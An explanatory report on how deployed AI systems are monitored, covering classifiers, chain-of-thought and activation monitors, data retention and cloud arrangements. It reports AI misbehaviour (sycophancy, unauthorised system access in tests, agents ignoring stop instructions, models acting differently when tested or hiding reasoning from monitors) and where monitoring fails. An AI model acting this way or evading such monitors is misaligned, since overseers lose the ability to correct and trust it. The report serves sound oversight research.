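# Who notices when deployed AI systems misbehave: monitoring, its gaps, and options for logging, audit and incident reporting

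## What does it take to notice that a deployed model is misbehaving?

Monitoring an AI system means continually collecting and reviewing records from the system while it is in use, to detect and explain problems. The companies that build AI models do some of this monitoring, as do the businesses, hospitals and government agencies that use the models, but ordinary users notice many of the problems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, and found that methods, good practice and even the vocabulary were still developing.

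How much anyone can notice depends heavily on where the model runs. Suppose a model has a small fault and reads day-first dates as month-first. A European permit expires on 03/04/2027, meaning 3 April, but the model gives the date as 4 March. It gives the same wrong date to a traveller using a consumer chatbot, a bank clerk using the bank's private assistant, and a logistics officer using an air-gapped military network, which has no connection to the internet or to the company that made the model.

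The traveller may spot the error and press the thumbs-down button. The company that runs the chatbot has the conversation and can search millions of others for the same mistake. At the bank, the clerk sees the answer, and the bank's technical staff can see it too if the bank keeps a copy. The model's maker may have no copy, because some contracts require zero data retention, meaning it does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. On the military network, only people with access to that network can see anything. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a product that needs no link to Google and whose software is brought in on a portable drive. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models in this form. For anyone outside such a network to learn of a wrong date, someone with access would have to deliberately report it to them.

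### Why testing before release misses some failures

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data, so nobody can work out everything it will do by reading its code. A deployed model is one that someone is using for real tasks. The developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. People rarely use a model on its own. It is usually combined with standing instructions (the system prompt), search tools, filters and a memory of earlier conversations, and a fault can start in any of these.

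Developers test models before release, sometimes at length, but mostly in controlled settings, as Rao and colleagues point out. The same input can also produce different outputs at different times. Some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

People also use deployed models in ways that developers didn't plan for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to ask ChatGPT deeply personal questions, which the company had seen much less often a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

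Testing can miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. If a fault appears once in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 typical prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. A service that answers ten million requests a day will produce the same fault about a hundred times daily.

Long tasks make misbehaviour harder to notice. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools, sometimes for hours, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents' surroundings change unpredictably both between and during sessions. A fault may also appear only under narrow conditions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a March 2026 change to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, affected only sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. After the idle period, the software discarded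 the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. The change got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own staff, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

That fault lay in the software around the model, which can change at any time. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

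### Four things to look for

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model for a forbidden purpose, such as planning a fraud. Most of the evidence is in the person's requests.

A malfunction is a failure by the system to do its job, such as the misread date. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes another from August 2025, when a misconfigured server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anyone who saw one of those answers would know that something had broken.

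A decline in quality is harder to see, because one mediocre answer proves little. To find a decline, someone has to know how well the system did earlier and measure it again on similar work.

Finally, a model can work fluently and still depart from what its developer intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, though each mention was harmless on its own. The company later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and traced the habit to a training reward that had favoured metaphors about creatures. Users and staff noticed the habit, but measuring it required access to a very large number of conversations.

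Malfunction, decline and departure from intent can all be unexpected behaviour, meaning behaviour that neither the model's developer nor its deployer intended or foresaw, whether or not it does harm. A system built to catch misuse can miss all of it. Many such systems rely on a classifier, a smaller automated model that scores inputs or outputs for signs of a problem. If the classifier is built to detect requests about weapons or fraud, it will be working as designed when it gives low scores to both the traveller's question about a permit and the wrong answer.

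OpenAI ran into the same limitation in its tests before release. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of good judgement. The company began to withdraw the update within days. Conversely, a monitor that measures only the quality of answers would give a high score to a model that was helping a swindler very well. So we learn little from a company's statement that it monitors its model unless we know what the company looks for.

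A model can misbehave without harming anyone. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The goblins fit neither definition. The wrong date is a small incident if it leads the traveller to pay to renew a permit a month early, and a near miss if the traveller checks with the issuing office first.

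Definitions of an AI incident vary. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the main ones in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm". Laws that require reports define narrower kinds of incident. Including near misses matters because they give warning before anyone is harmed. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without blame. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

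### Six links between a fault and a remedy

For people to notice a fault and do something useful about it, six things have to hold:

1. A signal exists: the fault has some visible effect.
2. A system or a person records it.
3. Someone may look at the record.
4. That person can recognise the problem.
5. Someone has the authority to act.
6. Others who run the same model hear about it.

An oversight gap is a break in any one of these links.

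Some faults leave obvious evidence, such as a missing folder after an agent deletes the wrong one. A wrong date, however, looks like a right one until somebody relies on it. When harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer and deployer may both miss it, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

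The record is usually a log, which stores what a system received, produced and did, with the time and the model version. Rao and colleagues describe workshops whose participants complained about logging across distributed infrastructure, where one machine may hold the question and another the action that followed. People other than the developer may also have a usable record. InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 session files during the Claude Code trouble.

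A record helps only if someone is allowed to read it. Anthropic wrote that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs behind its 2025 faults. Those controls protect users' privacy, so loosening them would also do some harm. On classified networks, a developer can be shut out completely. Anthropic cannot access even the risk scores that its government model records, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

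Noticing misbehavior requires a standard to compare the model's output against. A reviewer who sees "4 March" in a log has no reason to question the date without knowing that the permit came from Europe. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of trusted correct answers as a barrier to monitoring in general. Problems are also harder to notice in a large volume of data. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic at first had trouble telling complaints about Claude apart from the ordinary variation in user feedback.

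It is easy to overlook whether anyone has the authority to act on a problem. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" asked one participant in the US workshops. The bank clerk can complain and the bank can add an instruction about date formats, but only the developer can retrain its model. Even inside one company, the people who notice a problem may not decide what happens next. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because trial users liked it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that detection without the power to intervene may leave a hazard in place. It adds, however, that fixed limits on what a system may do can prevent some harm even when nobody has identified the particular danger. For example, blocking a system from deleting files protects them even if nobody notices it trying.

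If the bank corrects its own assistant and tells no one, the logistics officer, who uses the same model, will keep getting wrong dates. Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across developers, cloud companies and the businesses that build on a model. Participants in the US workshops noted that people have little incentive to report incidents.

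### Who holds the record

What it takes to notice misbehaviour depends largely on how the model is deployed. A business often uses a model through an API, an interface through which its software sends requests to the developer's servers. It can also buy access from a cloud company that hosts the model, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run without the developer. One workshop participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". For certified devices, the work of monitoring is divided. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers of health products to track technical drift and the organisations that adopt the products to check their safety in use, and warns that data silos may limit both.

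| Setting | Who holds the record | What the developer can see | Where the chain is most likely to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer service | The developer | Conversations, within its privacy rules | Recognition: there are too many conversations for people to read |
| Business API | The deployer, and the developer for as long as the contract allows | What the contract lets it keep and review | Access |
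| Cloud resale | The deployer and, depending on the terms, the cloud company | What the cloud company or the customer passes on | Access and sharing |
| Self-hosted open weights | The deployer, if it keeps logs | Nothing, unless the deployer reports it | Record and sharing; the developer also has no authority over the copies |
| Classified network | The government agency, or a contractor inside the network | Little or nothing | Access and sharing |
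| Certified safety-critical device | The manufacturer and the operator, often in separate systems | Its own technical data, plus what operators report | Record, because each side holds only part of it |

One model can belong to several of these rows at once, and a fault can look different in each. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer using Google's service would have had very little to notice. Anthropic had completed the repair on its own platforms and Google's by mid-September, but the repair on Amazon's was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

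## How do AI developers monitor the services they run themselves?

A developer that runs its own chatbot has access to the conversations, so it can check them as they happen and review them later. Usually, fast automated checks cover every exchange, slower ones cover whatever looks suspicious, and people read the small part that is left.

### From a request to a closed account

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a text message that poses as a bank and asks customers to confirm their account details. Before the user sees an answer, one classifier scores the request, and another may score the answer. These classifiers have to be small and fast because they run on every exchange while the user waits. If a score is above a threshold chosen by the developer, the service can refuse, or it can answer and flag the exchange for closer review. Sidhu and colleagues, who compared the published policies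 of 11 developers, report that Amazon describes systems that block or modify requests and answers that break its rules. xAI describes classifiers for requests about weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

The bank message is hard to judge on its own because a company training its staff to recognise fraud might ask for the same text. A larger model can reread the flagged exchange with the rest of the conversation, where the user may have mentioned a training course or a list of several thousand phone numbers. Engineers call this asynchronous monitoring. It runs after the fact and can use more computation, but by then the user may already have the message.

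Some problems show up only across many conversations. For example, forty new accounts asking for nearly the same bank message within an hour suggest organised fraud, though a single request would mean little. Developers also periodically run monitors over stored logs, and Sidhu and colleagues note that these reviews can find kinds of failure that real-time classifiers miss. The reviews are possible only if the logs still exist, and some business contracts don't let developers keep them.

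Next, a human investigator reads the suspicious exchanges, decides which are real problems and how serious they are, and passes those on to someone who can act. The fraudster might get a warning or lose the account. The investigator may also find that the model helps with fake bank messages far too readily. In that case, the developer has to change the model, its system prompt or the classifier, because closing one account will not stop other fraudsters from getting the same help.

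### Why most alerts are false

Real problems are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If 1,000 of 100 million exchanges contain a real problem, a fast classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges would produce 950 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alerts would point to a real problem.

Now add a slower check that keeps 90% of the true hits and only 1% of the false ones:

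| | True problems still in view | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fast classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the slower check | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the slower check cuts review time from about 8,400 hours to about 155. But it also drops 95 true problems that the fast classifier had flagged, so the two checks together miss 145 of the 1,000.

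The result depends heavily on how common the problem is. With ten true problems in the 100 million exchanges, the same checks would leave eight or nine real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so the share of real alerts would again fall below 1%. A new fault in a model may well start out this rare. The slower check also has to clear exchanges that the fast classifier wrongly flagged. If the developer trained both on similar examples, they may make similar mistakes, which would leave many more than 1,000 false alarms.

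A developer can measure its false alarms by reading a sample of alerts, but misses are much harder to measure. The 50 problems that the fast classifier missed are among more than 99 million unflagged exchanges, and a random sample of 10,000 of those exchanges has about a 0.5% chance of including even one of the problems. So the developer has to estimate its catch rate largely from test cases, which cover only the problems that somebody has thought of.

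Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for cases in which the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search covered records from testing and training rather than customers' conversations. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Reading those at five minutes each would have taken people more than 750,000 hours, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

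An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four. The search that selected transcripts for that scan had left out a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the set while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The arithmetic above doesn't account for this kind of miss because it assumes that every exchange enters the pipeline. Improving a classifier would not fix the problem, since the classifier never receives these records.

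Lowering the threshold catches more problems but gives staff more to read, and people who see many false alarms start to overlook real ones. Sidhu and colleagues expect this balance to become harder to keep as AI systems and their monitors grow.

### Finding patterns without reading the conversations

Classifiers look for problems that the developer has already described. To learn what else is going on, a developer needs some overview of its traffic, but people often tell chatbots things that they would not want the company's staff to read. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that gives analysts an overview without showing them individual conversations. It works roughly like this:

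1. A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details. The traveller's conversation from the example above might become "asks when a residence permit expires".
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users, since a very small group could point to a particular person.
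4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a description. Analysts see these along with the size of each group, and can follow how the groups change over time.

An overview of this kind can reveal uses that nobody planned for. For instance, a growing group of deeply personal questions might have alerted OpenAI to that use of ChatGPT sooner. The overview can also expose coordinated abuse, because similar requests from many accounts end up in the same group. If an analyst marks which conversations the classifiers flagged, a harmless group with many flags shows where the classifiers are too strict.

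The method is much weaker at finding mistakes in the model's answers, because a summary such as "Asks when a residence permit expires" is accurate whether the model gave the right date or the wrong one. A word search, which let OpenAI count mentions of goblins, can't pick out a misread date either. A developer could instead have the summarising model note every conversation in which the user objected to an answer, and then group the objections. That might reveal the date fault if enough travellers noticed it and complained in the chat.

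If only a handful of people have met a fault, the rule that protects their privacy may also hide their group from view. That protection is incomplete, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. To confirm a suspected problem, somebody still has to read real conversations, under whatever privacy rules apply.

Logs also don't show what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether the traveller paid to renew the permit a month early. Developers can learn some of this by asking users. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies use of Claude at scale and also interviews users directly. In one such study, published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 people answered questions about how they use AI and what they hope for and fear from it.

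### What the companies disclose

Sidhu and colleagues based their survey on each developer's published safety and security framework, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of its most capable models. The table shows part of their comparison for seven of the 11 developers. "Unclear" means the framework makes an ambiguous or general commitment without operational detail.

| Developer | Reporting channels | Monitoring of users | Monitoring of outputs | A detail from its policies |
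|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Security centres work around the clock |
| Anthropic | Explicit | Not mentioned | Explicit | Employees can report concerns anonymously |
| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned | Explicit | Unclear | Automated reading of a model's reasoning may follow if the model could undermine human control |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Unclear | The emphasis is on assessing risks before release |
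| Microsoft | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Customers get tools to monitor their own AI applications |
| OpenAI | Explicit | Explicit | Unclear | A monitoring and response plan exists, without operational details |
| xAI | Not mentioned | Explicit | Explicit | Alerts follow when measurements cross set thresholds |

Only two of the 11, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, explicitly say they trace what happens to outputs downstream. NVIDIA says it watermarks what its models generate so that others can recognise it. About half of the 11 indicate that they have a dedicated framework for investigating and responding to incidents.

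A "not mentioned" in the table is weak evidence that a company does nothing, and Sidhu and colleagues say their comparison does not cover the full extent of internal practice. OpenAI's framework includes no operational details of the company's monitoring, but in August 2026 OpenAI published a fairly detailed post about one of its monitoring systems. Such posts tend to be more informative than the frameworks but less binding, because a company can stop doing what it described in a post without changing any formal commitment.

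An "explicit" also doesn't show how well the monitoring works. To show that, a developer would have to publish how many alerts it gets, how many are real and how long a problem typically lasts before anyone notices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* partly addresses this by proposing that developers regularly publish a few measurements, including how well they oversee the actions of AI agents. These agents work on the company's own systems, so the measurement would still leave out customers' conversations.

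### Watching the user or watching the model

Developers do not appear to publish how they divide their effort between misuse and the model's own conduct, but their documents mostly discuss misuse when they cover customers' conversations. The safeguards in OpenAI's framework include usage monitoring to catch "adversarial users", in the words of Sidhu and colleagues, and xAI's include models that examine users' behaviour for signs of bad intent. Even output monitoring largely looks for content that breaks the company's rules.

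Developers also work hard to test their defences against misuse. Anthropic uses classifiers to guard against requests about chemical and biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 it set a goal of having an internal method that could find jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past such safeguards, at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports that it reached the goal in October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

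This emphasis is reasonable because help with a biological weapon could contribute to a very large number of deaths, while most wrong answers do little damage. Classifiers are also easier to build for known dangers than for faults nobody has imagined. But as a result, ordinary unexpected behaviour in a consumer service is discovered mostly through complaints, broad statistics and luck.

Developers watch the model's own conduct more closely in tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of unintended action, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. All the cases came from tests and the company's own use of Claude, and Anthropic judged that they had minimal effect in the real world.

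OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of this kind of monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computation. The investigators examine the model's tool use, any reasoning it wrote down and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

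OpenAI also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes, but it counts from when the monitoring system flags the activity. A problem that the detectors miss for a week would not count against that target. The monitoring covers training and evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of one called Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covered all use with tools. Before the summer of 2026, the company focused on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models could reach sensitive systems, and did not monitor every run that used tools.

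OpenAI extended its monitoring after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported changes to its monitoring and containment systems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after it disclosed that Claude had gained access to real computer systems during tests. Both companies had been monitoring their models before these events but concluded that they had to do more.

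OpenAI says that monitoring at this depth uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say what share of its total computing it now monitors. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that customers will not pay for it. Checking every consumer conversation as thoroughly would be expensive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which probably helps explain why the public accounts describe such checks mainly for internal work.

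OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and EU law in mind, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It covers only catastrophic or "systemic" risks, so the company decides whether anyone looks for lesser faults, such as a misread date.

Users can do some of the monitoring on long tasks. OpenAI has described a monitor for long-running sessions that can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. The company tested it by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions, or actions contrary to its developer's intentions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but replaying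 known cases cannot show how well the monitor would catch kinds of misconduct the company has not seen before.

### Reading what the model writes to itself

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it. If an agent deletes a customer's folder, the record of its actions shows only the deletion. The reasoning might show that the agent mistook the folder for temporary files, or that it had read an instruction to keep the folder and deleted it anyway. These two problems need very different fixes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

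Researchers have doubted for some time that the advantage will last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Encouragingly, OpenAI found in March 2026 that models were surprisingly poor at controlling what their written reasoning contained, which suggested that they might also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. Models had even less control when they were given more training after the initial stage or more time to reason.

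The company's later results are less comforting. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful: solving problems without writing any reasoning down, which leaves a monitor with nothing to read, and controlling what the reasoning contains, which could mislead the monitor. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at working without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and training on text produced by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

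That last finding is in tension with the one from March, in which more training after the initial stage was associated with less control. The effect may depend on the kind of training. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

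Written reasoning is only one source of evidence, and the model's internal activity is another. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The simplest way to use them for monitoring is to train a small classifier to distinguish activations collected from examples of some unwanted behaviour from those collected during ordinary work. The detectors at the start of OpenAI's internal system inspect activity of this kind. They need little extra computation, since the model computes the numbers anyway, so they can run all the time.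 But like any classifier, they are best at finding the kinds of behaviour their makers chose to look for.

A more open-ended method translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more of their information the description must have carried.

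The researchers used the method when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although it had not written this. That is valuable information for a developer that relies on tests. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to read. Because a description can sound plausible but be wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

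Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from long-term research into how models function towards safety work that could produce results within six to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already bases monitors in its live services on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

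Activation monitors also have to run on the machines that run the model, because activations are not part of the answer a customer receives. A developer can easily arrange this on its own servers, but needs the operator's cooperation on somebody else's.

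## What is lost when a customer runs the model?

When a business builds a model into its own software, the model's developer may keep a month of the traffic, or may not know that anyone is using the model.

### The developer's own API

By default, OpenAI stores "abuse monitoring logs" of its API traffic for up to 30 days. They may contain prompts, answers and their classifier scores. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

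Anthropic describes its default for keeping API data in two slightly different ways. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that it deletes what API customers send and receive within 30 days. Its *API and data retention* says that it keeps no conversation content by default, except with its most capable models. Either way, if a classifier flags a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. When a customer sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years.

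So most of the interactions still on record after the first month either triggered a misuse classifier or led to a complaint. If the model misreads a date and the bank clerk never notices, neither happens, and the developer has at most 30 days to come across the mistake.

### Zero data retention

Some customers want no logs. Anthropic and OpenAI offer zero data retention (ZDR), but only to customers they approve, and OpenAI makes those customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

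Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements have exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them. ZDR also does not cover features that cannot work without storing data, such as file storage and large batch jobs.

Automated checks also continue, but according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the checks compatible with ZDR before August 2026 looked at each interaction individually, so they could miss patterns that appear only across many interactions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. The repetition makes the attack easy to spot,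 but only for someone who has kept the earlier attempts.

ZDR probably hinders the detection of unexpected behaviour more than the detection of misuse. Misuse classifiers still work on a single exchange, but to find a fault that no classifier covers, people usually have to review old conversations, and ZDR leaves none to review. If the bank reports its wrong date, the developer's engineers can try to reproduce the error, but they can't search other ZDR customers' traffic to find out how often it happens.

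### Why customers want the records gone

A prompt to a company's internal assistant may contain a loan application, a patient's notes, plans for a merger or a lawyer's advice. If the developer keeps a copy, the information can leak from one more place, and a court can demand it from one more company. The people described in the prompts have usually had no say in this. A patient who confides in a doctor can reasonably argue that engineers at an AI company should not be able to read the conversation, even if reading it would help them improve the model.

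Businesses also have practical reasons to keep their data from outsiders. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than 100 businesses, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. If a business lets another supplier store its data, it has to tell its own customers and update its contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, reports on the safety of drugs, or financial information that is not yet public. Their own reviewers have the training and clearance to see this material, which a developer's reviewers generally lack. If a law firm shares a client's confidential communications with outsiders, this can sometimes weaken the legal privilege that keeps those communications out of court.

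Data-protection law also discourages retention. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not forbid a supplier to hold personal data for 30 days, but it requires a lawful reason for holding the data and limits how much the supplier holds and for how long. A bank therefore has to be able to justify every extra copy. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the restriction in reporting that banks, health providers and law firms could not adopt models with compulsory retention because storing the data would violate privacy rules, including the regulation.

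The amount of confidential material at stake is also growing. According to Willing, an agent that works through a company's files and applications can come across far more of it than a chatbot that reads one customer-service transcript.

These objections mattered commercially in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even for customers that had ZDR for older ones. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relays a report that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic barred its staff from reading stored conversations by default, let only a small group of approved reviewers open flagged ones, and recorded each access in a tamper-proof log. Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept. In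 August OpenAI announced a way to keep offering ZDR for its most capable models, and by early September Anthropic had announced one too.

### Keeping the logs in the customer's cloud

Both schemes separate storing the data from searching it. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep its recent traffic in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

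OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also searches across related interactions. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. If the customer appeals, it can choose to show OpenAI the conversation.

Neither scheme covers every customer. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule remains the default for the Fable and Mythos models, including Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR until the new safeguards reach them. During that time Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic.

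OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, after written notice. In the milder form of withdrawal, it stores encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. It can also keep the content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

These schemes could recover much of what ZDR hides about misuse, and perhaps some of what it hides about agents, such as OpenAI's example of an agent that keeps working after a user has told it to stop. But both would probably miss a misread date, because it would not look like a cyberattack or a disobedient agent. Leaving the review to customers also means that if the bank's staff dismiss a flag as a false alarm and tell nobody, the developer loses one of its few ways to measure how well its monitoring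 works.

### The same model from different clouds

Many companies buy a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft because they already keep their data there. If the cloud company runs the model itself, it also holds the records and does the monitoring. In other arrangements, the developer holds the records and does the monitoring, even though the customer pays the cloud company.

On Microsoft's cloud, what a model's developer can see depends on whose model the customer chooses. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models without any connection to OpenAI's own services, and OpenAI cannot see the prompts or answers. When it sells Claude, Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that operates the model and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic's safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's reviewers even when Claude runs on Microsoft's servers, so a customer's data can leave Microsoft's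 cloud. InfoQ also quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, prohibits using Claude this way for that reason.

Amazon sells Claude in two ways. Anthropic handles the data on Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handles it on Amazon Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic store Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. AWS's *Data retention* now treats that data-sharing setting as a leftover. AWS keeps the data, does any human review itself and passes no content to Anthropic, so customers get the same model with more privacy, but Anthropic can no longer see their traffic.

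The table sets out some of the current arrangements.

| Model and seller | What the seller or developer keeps | Who may read it | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models from Microsoft | A sample of prompts and answers, if automated checks find signs of abuse | Authorised Microsoft staff | No prompts or answers |
| Older Claude models on Bedrock, such as Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | No prompts or answers |
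| Claude Fable models on Bedrock | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | No prompts or answers |
| The newest Claude and GPT models from Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff, if flagged | The developer's automated tools help to analyse the logs |
| Most Gemini models from Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Authorised Google staff | Google is the developer |

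Contracts can reduce these records further. Customers with a Google Cloud master agreement are exempt by default from the prompt logging in the last row. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review. Its automated checks may still examine prompts and answers as they pass through, but Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without storage and human review.

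Even specialists may find it hard to tell who can see customers' data. Google Cloud's terms require customers of Claude Fable 5 to share their data with Anthropic, but Anthropic describes the retained data as staying within Google's environment. One of these accounts may be out of date.

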